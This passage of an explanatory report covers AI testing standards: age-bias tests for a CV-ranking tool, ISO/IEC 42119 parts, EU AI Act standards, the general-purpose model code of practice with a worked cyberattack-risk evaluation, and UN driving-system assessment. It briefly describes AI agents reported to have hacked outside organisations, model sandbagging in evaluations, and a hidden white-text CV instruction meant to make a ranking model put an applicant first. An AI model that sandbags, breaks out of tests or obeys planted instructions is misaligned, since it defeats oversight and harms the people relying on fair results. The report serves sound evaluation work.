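Some risk remains, because the tool could still infer age from an old email provider or the name of obsolete software. A second test could compare outcomes for real applicants. Suppose 64 of 400 applicants over 50 reach the top fifth (16%), compared with 336 of 1,600 younger ones (21%). The gap is five percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about four. This comparison covers every clue to age, but it can't separate bias from real differences in qualifications. The paired CVs can, but only for the clues that testers thought to change. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, the second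 adds assurance.

With a tenth as many applicants, the second test would have a margin of about 13 points, and the seller could complete it while learning almost nothing.

Other risks call for tests at other levels:

| Test level | Listed risk | Test technique | Completion criterion | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Training data include too few older people | Compare the data with the people who actually apply | Testers have compared every age band and explained each large gap | The data may contain managers' biased judgements |
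| Model | The model marks down older applicants | Metamorphic testing with paired CVs | Testers have run 1,000 pairs and investigated each one that crosses the cutoff | Clues to age other than dates |
| System | The tool loses part of a CV when it reads the file | Equivalence partitioning: sort files into groups that should behave alike, and test some from each | Testers have covered every group and no serious fault is open | File layouts that nobody listed |
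| Acceptance | Recruiters treat the ranking as a final decision | Scenario testing with recruiters | Twenty recruiters have completed every scenario | Busy recruiters may check less when nobody is watching |

Tests at several levels can still miss the same problem. Developers call the answers attached to their data "ground truth", but ISO/IEC notes that these answers need not match the real world. If the tool was trained on ratings from managers who underrated older staff, predicting those ratings accurately would reproduce the managers' bias. Checking the data only for missing or inconsistent entries would not reveal this bias, and neither would testing the model against the same ratings. The paired CVs offer some protection because they don't depend on the ratings. The seller could also look for a measure of performance that managers do not control.

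The seller can use risk exposure to decide where to focus its testing, but not to judge whether another test would find anything new. If it responded to a score of 20 by running 10,000 pairs of CVs instead of 1,000, it would still miss the old email provider. The ranking also leaves out any risk that nobody listed. Exploratory work such as red teaming is useful partly because it can add to the list.

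ISO/IEC also calls for ongoing monitoring, in which the company periodically repeats the initial model tests to check whether an update has changed the model. The seller should include recent CVs each time, because the old ones can't show whether the applicants have changed.

### The other parts of the series

Part 2 was the first of the 42119 series to appear, as the certification company SGS noted in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). Public catalogues list three more specialised parts, though such catalogues can lag behind the committees' work:

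| Part | Subject | Latest status listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, registered for approval on 6 February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | In development; project registered on 15 April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality assessment of text-to-text generative AI | New project proposal |

All four are voluntary technical specifications. National members voted on the first final draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between July and September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October. The second attempt is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, which the ANSI web store lists as the most recent version.

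The 2025 draft covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. It therefore uses "evaluation" more narrowly than NIST's TEVV outline, which treats testing as one kind of evaluation. The draft puts benchmarking under evaluation, but a benchmark is a test in NIST's terms. Anyone comparing two suppliers' reports needs to check which definitions each one used.

For the ranking tool, engineers might use a formal method to prove that extra relevant experience never lowers a score if nothing else changes. Such a proof is realistic for a small scoring model but generally not for a large language model. Simulation is less relevant, since the draft discusses it mainly for physical systems such as self-driving cars.

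Evaluation in the draft includes calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens. One standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort N predictions into groups, with n predictions in each group, and average the gaps between predicted and actual success:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |actual success rate − average predicted success rate|

Suppose the seller runs the tool on the CVs of 400 people whom an employer hired in the past. The tool gives 100 of them an 80% chance of doing well, and 60% of that group did. It gives the other 300 a 30% chance, and 30% did. The ECE is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0, or five points. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, is 20 points, and it occurs among the people the tool ranks highest, who are the ones employers would interview. As with ARIA's scores, a fairly good average can hide the result that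 matters most. Neither measure can identify good applicants whom the employer turned down, because those applicants have no work record to check.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* would cover systems that take a written prompt and reply in text. The proposal combines several methods, including red teaming, and would explain how to analyse and interpret the results. This could make it the most useful part for chatbots, but it builds on Part 7, the red-teaming document, which is unfinished.

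### Automated evaluation without red teaming

Governments have also started to write shared guidance. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests of AI models. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

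ISO/IEC's procedure starts with a risk and may lead to a test at any level. The network's document starts with the purpose of an evaluation and helps evaluators choose an existing benchmark, so it roughly corresponds to model testing alone. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The document notes that evaluators may find it useful to combine automated tests with other kinds in a "layered" approach, but it doesn't explain how.

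Within those limits, the advice is good. One of its examples is a hiring tool, for which a business might prioritise recall (the share of strong candidates that the tool finds) or precision (the share of its selected candidates who are strong). Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. One version of the tool selects 200 people, 90 of them strong, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. Another selects 80 people, 60 of them strong, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Which version is better depends on whether the employer would rather hold extra interviews or miss strong candidates. Neither measure would reveal if all the missed candidates were over 50.

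The network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score. For example, a program can count how often the ranking tool agrees with past hiring decisions, but this doesn't show whether those decisions were good. The network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This would help only if the people judged the CVs afresh instead of following the managers' old ratings.

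A guide to one method can reasonably leave out the others. But the network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and some of their clients may never pay for a second kind. A client who buys only an automated evaluation should at least get a list of what it left out.

### Red teaming the model or the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that current AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact. Red teams originally challenged people's plans and assumptions, often before anyone had acted on them. Many AI companies instead use red teams to attack systems they have already built.

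A red team that focused on the ranking model might sensibly try hiding an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to put that applicant first. But the team might never ask whether a recruiter could sell advice on beating the ranking or whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked CVs, and it would not ask whether the employer needs a ranking at all.

Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. Model red teaming would continue, while system red teaming would cover seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether AI is necessary and what the system must never do. Later, it would examine how people might game the system or rely on it too much.

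The criticism is convincing about what model-only work misses, since an attack on the ranking model can't show what recruiters do with the ranking. The proposed remedy has less support. The paper argues for it from experience in cybersecurity and from systems theory, but does not measure whether system-level teams find more serious problems for the same money. The remedy also broadens "red teaming" to include asking whether a project is a good idea, so a company could hold one critical meeting and report that it had red-teamed its product. Reports would need to state which stages the team examined and what it had access to.

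ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* addresses part of the criticism, because a team that followed it properly would have to examine more than the model. It gives guidance on red teaming "AI systems" of all types and includes recommendations for building red teaming into the system's life cycle.

But ISO/IEC defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs. A company could read that as covering the software but not the recruiters, their incentives or the applicants. Part 2 is somewhat broader, since its list of areas to check for risks includes human oversight of decisions that the system supports. The scope of Part 7 does not mention challenging the decision to build a system, which Majumdar and colleagues consider essential. The committee could still add this, because Part 7 is unfinished, and the German standards body DIN lists it as an early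 work item on its page for the red-teaming project.

### What a certificate covers

Two ISO/IEC standards from 2023 connect these tests to how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. The seller of the ranking tool could use 42001 to establish who must assess risks and when, 23894 to carry out the assessment, and the 42119 series to develop tests for the risks identified. The seller would then use the test results to update the risk assessment.

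The standards leave room for disagreement about whose losses count. ISO/IEC 23894 follows a general risk-management standard in defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while Part 2 of the 42119 series defines it as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity. An older applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks low will probably never find out, so the mistake may have no effect on the seller's commercial objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider effects on individuals and society, but a seller that thought mainly of its own losses could score the severity as 1 instead of 5. That would cut the exposure from 20 to 4 and remove most of the testing budget.

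A company can have an outside auditor certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor checks whether the company has the required processes and follows them. The certification does not cover any product's test results. If the company's own policy allowed a gap of ten percentage points between age groups, a tool with a nine-point gap would comply. The company might also record a bad result, have the responsible manager accept the risk, and release the tool, and still be following its procedures.

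The certificate is still useful evidence that the seller ran its planned tests, kept the results and assigned someone to deal with failures. These practices also matter for the next version. An employer that wants to know how the tool treats older applicants should ask for the test report, including the version tested, the number of applicants and the remaining risks.

### The European standards

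The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory. Because the law aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, a seller can't consider only its own losses. The Act sets demanding rules for high-risk systems, and the Estonian standards body EVS lists hiring and employment among the key examples. General-purpose models have separate rules.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing voluntary standards to help companies comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

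The quality-management standard is the furthest along so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The word "quality" could mislead an employer. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard addresses Article 17 of the Act and that "quality" here means compliance. Article 17 concerns the provider's quality management system, so the standard has much the same limit as ISO/IEC 42001. Following it supports a presumption about how the seller manages its work, but not about whether the tool ranks people accurately or fairly.

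The risk-management standard will probably have more influence on which tests companies choose, but it is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft known as prEN 18228, went to national members for comment in May. A draft on keeping logs, which would help companies monitor their systems, went out for comment the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as that draft's expected publication date.

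To publish delayed standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let them skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would wait for the next version. The plan also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers, and several committee members warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Their concern seems most serious for risk management. If the first version has a known weakness in its guidance on estimating harm, companies could choose tests based on that guidance before a second version corrects it.

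The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, before most of the standards were ready. The European Union cited the delayed standards when it changed the timetable in Regulation 2026/1744. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the extension at up to two years.

The delay makes sense for a standard like the one on logging, which would otherwise have arrived about ten months after the rules it supports. But applicants will wait longer for the Act's protection, although EU law already prohibits age discrimination in hiring. The seller has little reason to postpone its tests, because the 29119 series and Part 2 of the 42119 series are already available, and a test with paired CVs requires neither a European standard nor a certificate.

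## The EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but its rules for general-purpose models already apply. These models can do many tasks, and companies build products such as chatbots and programming assistants on them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the models' most advanced abilities.

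The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out all the steps from identifying a risk to deciding whether to release the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test these models.

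### Which models and developers it covers

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). According to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the experts who chaired the code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk rules. They thought the threshold might have been right when only a handful of models exceeded it, but warned that it could soon stop working well.

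The chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them, so an airline with a chatbot would not normally have to follow it. The model's developer must still consider the tools and software that people are likely to connect to the model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Signing gives less protection than following a European standard for high-risk systems would, because the code is explicitly not conclusive evidence of compliance.

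The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. By the time the first companies signed, Meta had already announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

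### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

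Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect another, then a fine if it still does not answer.

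Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation, so testing also needs risk management.

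It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption also exempts testing. The code goes further than the Act, because signatories commit to assessing risks during development, continuing development only if the risks are acceptable, and running models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes). But if the lawyers are right, the Commission might be unable to fine a company for breaking those commitments during a test.

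The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can get advice from a European Commission panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

### From a scenario to a choice of tests

Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks:

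- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure.

To handle the cyberattack risk, a hypothetical developer could start with a scenario in which criminal groups with little technical skill use its new model to break into small companies' networks and demand ransoms. It would then define risk tiers, which the code requires to be measurable, to be based on what the model can do, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer might decide that a model reaches the "serious" tier if it can take control of 60% of a set of practice networks without human help.

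The developer next gathers information that does not depend on the model by searching incident databases, interviewing experts and checking what rival models can do. It learns that these groups fail in about nine attempts out of ten, usually because they cannot adapt when something unexpected happens. This should influence the choice of tests, because a quiz about computer security would not show whether the model can adapt.

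The developer then evaluates the model. The code's examples of methods include "Q&A sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming" and other kinds of attack on the model. Other examples are uplift studies, simulations and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait so they can study it. If the relevant knowledge is classified, evaluators can use a harmless substitute. Whichever methods developers choose, they must include open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour.

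Samwald and colleagues leave the choice of methods open because the best methods are still changing and different risks need different tests. A practice network, for example, can't be used to test for manipulation. They also want developers to be able to adopt better methods as these appear.

Signatories' choice of methods is limited because they commit to evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that ran only question sets could break this commitment, even though the code lists them. NIST also lets organisations choose their methods, but nobody enforces its voluntary framework, whereas the AI Office can challenge a developer's choice.

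### What makes an evaluation good enough

An appendix to the code sets quality requirements for these evaluations. They must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

**Internal validity** means that the results are accurate for the test setting. If a practice network crashes and a program records the crash as the model's failure, the score is wrong even for the practice networks. Developers can reduce such errors by reading transcripts, repeating tests, using enough tasks and keeping test material out of the training data.

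**External validity** means that the results are a good guide to what happens outside the test. The practice networks have no staff who might notice an intruder, so they could make the model look too dangerous. But they may be better maintained than many real networks, which would make it look too safe. The developer can document these differences and try other environments, but it should not assume that the two errors cancel out.

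Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. It helps people find accidents and false reports, but repeating a flawed test exactly also reproduces its flaws.

#### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is technical work that draws out a model's full abilities. Evaluators can give the model more computing time, better tools or clearer instructions, or train it further for the task. They can also use a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Without this work, a model may score low only because the evaluators used it poorly.

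Under the code, developers' tests must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the developers expect customers to use it. The criminals in the scenario cannot write sophisticated software, but they may be able to download it, so the developer should test the model with the best tools the criminals could get.

Elicitation must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Extra computing time alone may not prevent this, because a model that recognises a test could still underperform.

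#### People, time and access

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Evidence of expertise can include a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Teams also need enough staff, computing power and engineering help. The code suggests that at least 20 working days to evaluate a model is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

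### Independent evaluators and the exceptions

Developers must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. An evaluator is independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. A small firm that gets most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify.

External evaluators add much less if they only rerun the developer's tests, which would miss the same problems again. The code requires them to conduct evaluations but does not specify how much these must differ from the developer's own.

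As one exception, a developer may proceed without a qualified evaluator if it cannot find one after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Another exception covers a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves money on small updates, but the comparison relies heavily on benchmarks, which may miss changes in how the model tends to behave.

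Small increases could also add up. If each of ten releases scores one point higher than the last, the tenth is ten points above the original model. A release that skips external testing can apparently still serve as the next reference model if it completed the rest of the process. The developer could avoid this by always comparing new models with the last one that external evaluators tested.

### Six results for one risk

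Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report with its results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Published system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, can contain similar evidence. In this invented report on the cyberattack risk, the developer uses several methods and gives them different weights:

| Method | Result | Weight | Reason |
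|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions | 91% correct, compared with 88% for the previous model | Low | The criminals mainly lack the ability to adapt, not facts |
| Practice networks, basic setup | Model takes over 6 of 40 | Low | Criminals could get better tools |
| Practice networks, after elicitation | Model takes over 14 of 40 | High | Tests the ability that defines the risk tier |
| Same networks, external evaluator | Model takes over 20 of 40 | Highest | Stronger elicitation by an independent team |
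| Uplift study, 60 novices in each group | 20% succeed with the model, 10% without | Medium | Closest to the scenario, but small |
| Red teaming of safeguards | 2 of 10 testers get the model's full help | High for safeguards only | Does not measure what the model can do |

The external evaluator's result conflicts with the developer's. The model took over the same 14 networks in both tests, plus six more in the external one. If the two setups were equally good, all six extra takeovers would occur in the same test only about one time in 32, so the developer's elicitation was probably inadequate.

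The highest result should count most, provided that the evaluators have repeated it to rule out luck. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may mean that the evaluators did not find the right approach. The average of the two results, 17 networks, would therefore be a poor estimate of what the model can do.

The uplift study also seems to conflict with the results from the practice networks. The model could take control of half the networks by itself, but only 20% of the novices who used it succeeded. They might have given it poor instructions, since they used an ordinary chat window while the external evaluator used specialised software. If someone published that software, novices could do much better without any change to the model.

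The study was also too small to measure uplift precisely. The difference of ten percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 23, so the model might not help at all or might help a lot.

The code has no rule for combining these results, so the developer has to justify its own weights. To help the AI Office check the results, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A fault in 10% of the transcripts would be absent from all five samples 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should if the decision depends heavily on one test.

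### From test results to a risk estimate

The developer now models how the abilities it measured could lead to harm. In this scenario, a group must try the model, get past its safeguards, and then succeed in an attack that would otherwise have failed. A simple calculation is:

Extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

Suppose there are 50 such groups, and each makes ten attempts a year. The red team's result suggests that 20% would get past the safeguards, and the uplift study suggests that the model adds ten percentage points to their chance of success. That gives 500 × 0.2 × 0.1, or ten extra attacks a year. Other values are also compatible with the tests:

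| Assumption | Attempts with the model's help | Added chance of success | Extra attacks | Damage at €2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 100 | 10 points | 10 | €20 million |
| Half get past the safeguards | 250 | 10 points | 25 | €50 million |
| The same, with high uplift | 250 | 23 points | About 58 | €115 million |

The code requires estimates of both probability and severity, but they can be as simple as "moderate" or "unlikely, high impact". A word like "moderate" would not distinguish €20 million from €115 million. Numbers can also mislead. The figure of 50 groups, for example, may be little more than a guess, but readers can see it and change it.

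Monitoring after release can improve the estimate. The code's suggestions include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for reported flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Suppose the developer traces 40 accounts to criminal groups and finds that 16 of them, or 40%, got useful help. That is twice the rate suggested by the red team's result, so the central estimate rises to 20 extra attacks and €40 million a year. The true figures could be higher, because the most careful criminals may be the hardest to trace.

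The risk analysis includes monitoring after a model's release. If monitoring shows that a risk could have become unacceptable, developers may have to update the Model Report. They also use information from earlier models when they assess a new one.

### Safety margins and the release decision

A safety margin requires a developer to act before a test result reaches the limit. Under the code, the margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the evaluations, and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

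The invented developer chooses a margin of 15 percentage points, so it treats the "serious" tier as reached at 45% of practice networks instead of 60%. Its own result of 35% is below that threshold, but the external evaluator's 50% is above it. If either the margin or the external test had been missing, the developer could have concluded that the model had not reached the tier.

Even this margin is probably too small. A result of 20 networks out of 40 has a sampling error of about 15 points, so chance alone could account for the whole margin. If better tools improved the previous model's score by ten points in the year after its release, the developer should allow for that too. A margin of 25 points would lower the line to 35%, and the developer's own result would then have triggered action.

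The margin must also account for how accurate similar assessments have been. If external evaluators repeatedly get scores 15 points higher than the developer does, the developer should add 15 points to its future results and keep a separate margin for the remaining uncertainty.

A signatory may proceed only if it considers both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. In this case, the developer could limit advanced cybersecurity help to customers whose identity and work it has checked.

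That would not change what the model can do, so the decision to release it would depend much more on the safeguards. The code requires developers to test safeguards more thoroughly the more the release decision relies on them. Ten red teamers might be enough to test a minor safeguard, but not one that is the main reason to consider a dangerous model safe to release.

### Objections and replies

#### Developers choose their own tests

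Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to developers.

Signatories must disclose some of this to the AI Office, including why they chose their criteria for acceptable risk and how they ran and scored their evaluations. But the code's list of what to report about evaluations does not include tests the developer considered and rejected, or why it stopped testing. The invented developer could have stopped after its own result of 35% and produced a reassuring report. Asking developers to set a stopping rule before they begin would be an easy improvement.

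#### The thresholds are vague

The code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" tiers and margins, so one developer could set its limit at 60% of practice networks and another at 80%. If their practice networks also differed, the two limits could not be compared.

A good argument against writing numerical limits into the code is that nobody yet knows the right numbers, and fixed ones would quickly become outdated. The AI Office could still compare developers' limits by running the same test on several models and asking each developer how its own limit corresponds to the result.

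#### External access is limited

Developers usually choose their external evaluators, and exceptions allow some models to go without external evaluation. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. These protections are useful, but the code does not define an adequate number.

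The Commission can also carry out its own evaluations. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, it can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. Where necessary to protect an evaluation, it can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the questions and train future models on them. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a model's release.

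These powers address much of the objection in principle. But a small evaluation unit cannot examine every model in depth, so it will need to appoint outside experts or choose carefully which models to examine.

#### Compliance is costly

A team of five that spends 20 working days on each of the four listed risks would need 400 person-days. At €1,000 a day, this would cost €400,000, excluding computing and external evaluators. Training a model at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. At €2 an hour, that would cost about €14 million, and larger models cost much more. The evaluation staff would therefore add about 3% to the computing cost of the smallest models above the threshold.

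Delay may matter more to developers than money, since a month can be a long time when competitors are releasing new models. Developers can save time by running evaluations in parallel and starting with earlier versions of the model, but they still need to test the final version. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. These concessions are reasonable for paperwork, but a dangerous model needs the same quality of testing whether it comes from a small company or a large one.

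## The United Nations approach to automated driving

The EU code leaves each developer of a general-purpose model to decide how to combine its tests. Vehicle regulators working through the United Nations are more specific. They give each method its own role, which includes checking the other methods.

The work takes place at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum also includes China, Japan and the United States. It concerns automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on. Manufacturers design each system for an operational design domain, a stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive.

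In 2019 the car makers' international association, OICA, proposed combining an audit, physical tests and a drive in real traffic (Lujan Tutusaus and Flix Viñas, *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval*). A UNECE working group expanded this into five "pillars" supported by a catalogue of driving scenarios. In June 2021 the vehicle forum adopted the group's master document as a reference for people writing regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)*, 2021).

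### Five pillars and a catalogue

The master document explains why no one method is enough. Methods differ in how far testers can control the conditions, how closely those conditions resemble real traffic, and how many situations they can cover. In outline, the pillars compare like this:

| Pillar | What evaluators do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the driving software in a virtual world | Covers thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Depends on accurate models of sensors, brakes and people |
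| Track tests | Drive the real vehicle on a closed course | Real hardware in conditions that testers can control and repeat | Slow and costly; few scenarios; dummies instead of people |
| Real-world tests | Drive on public roads | Real traffic, weather and people | Testers can't choose or repeat events, and a mistake can hurt someone |
| Audit | Examine the manufacturer's safety management, records and test methods | Reaches design decisions that no test drive reveals | Good records can describe a poor system |
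| In-service monitoring and reporting | Collect data from vehicles in use | Far more driving than any test | Finds a problem only after the public has met it |

Some pillars are also used to check others. Lujan Tutusaus and Flix Viñas, who work for the vehicle-testing company Applus IDIADA, explain that track tests help validate the simulator. A drive in real traffic can show that the manufacturer has not merely tuned its system to the known test scenarios. Auditors assess how well the pillars complement each other and whether the scenarios cover enough situations. In its framework, NIST advises organisations to consider whether each measurement adds something unique, whereas under the UN method this is part of an auditor's work.

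The catalogue describes driving situations without reference to any particular technology, so evaluators can use the same scenario for every manufacturer and in several kinds of test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that evaluators often choose the scenarios hardest for a system, and recommends also including common ones to learn how the system performs across its whole domain.

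The catalogue is also the most obvious source of common-cause failure in the method. If it lacks a situation, simulation and track tests will both miss it, however well testers carry them out. Road tests and monitoring offer some protection because real traffic can include situations that are not in the catalogue.

### How many miles would be enough

Driving on public roads might seem the most direct way to show that a system is safe, but deaths are too rare for this to work before release. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, compared automated vehicles with the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

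P(no deaths) = e^(−λm)

To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse than the average, the distance must be long enough that a system at the average rate would complete it without a death only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

m = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The same statistics give these distances for other goals:

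| Goal | Miles | Time for the 100-car fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Show that injuries are no more common than 77 per 100 million miles, if none occurs | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Show that deaths are no more common than average, if none occurs | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, if one death occurs | 435 million | 20 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that the death rate is 20% below average, with an 80% chance of succeeding if it is | 11 billion | 500 years |

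Most good systems would also fail the 275-million-mile test. A system with half the average death rate would have only a 22% chance of finishing it without a death.

In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. At the average rates for human drivers, that distance would involve about one death and 77 injuries. A large fleet can therefore now produce useful statistics on injuries, provided analysts compare it with people driving in the same places. Otherwise, robotaxis that mostly use city streets would look safer partly because they avoid the dangers of fast rural roads.

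These miles are driven after release, and not all by the same system. A software update can introduce a fault that the previous version did not have, so in principle the count starts again with each update. A fleet of 3,067 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 20 months to cover 275 million miles, but its owner might replace the software every two months. In that time the fleet would cover about 28 million miles, and a release with the same fatality rate as the average driver would have a 74% chance of covering that distance without a death.

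The manufacturer can count the earlier miles only if it has good reason to think that the update made nothing worse. It can't get that reason from the miles themselves, so it has to rerun scenarios in the simulator, repeat some on the track, and check how engineers control changes. So although larger fleets have made monitoring much more informative, the other pillars are still necessary.

### One scenario through every pillar

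A hypothetical manufacturer wants to know whether its robotaxi can handle a school bus that has stopped to let children off. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop and wait until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm.

The catalogue entry begins as a one-sentence description: a car approaches a stopped school bus, and a child may cross the road. Engineers then turn this description into variables. With nine approach speeds, ten distances at which the bus's lights start flashing, eight stop durations and five combinations of weather and lighting, the scenario has 3,600 versions.

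**Simulation.** The engineers run all 3,600 versions. The simulated car fails 40, mostly when the lights start flashing late, so they change the software until the car passes them all. In the closest case, on a wet road, the car brakes from 50 km/h and stops one metre short of the child's path.

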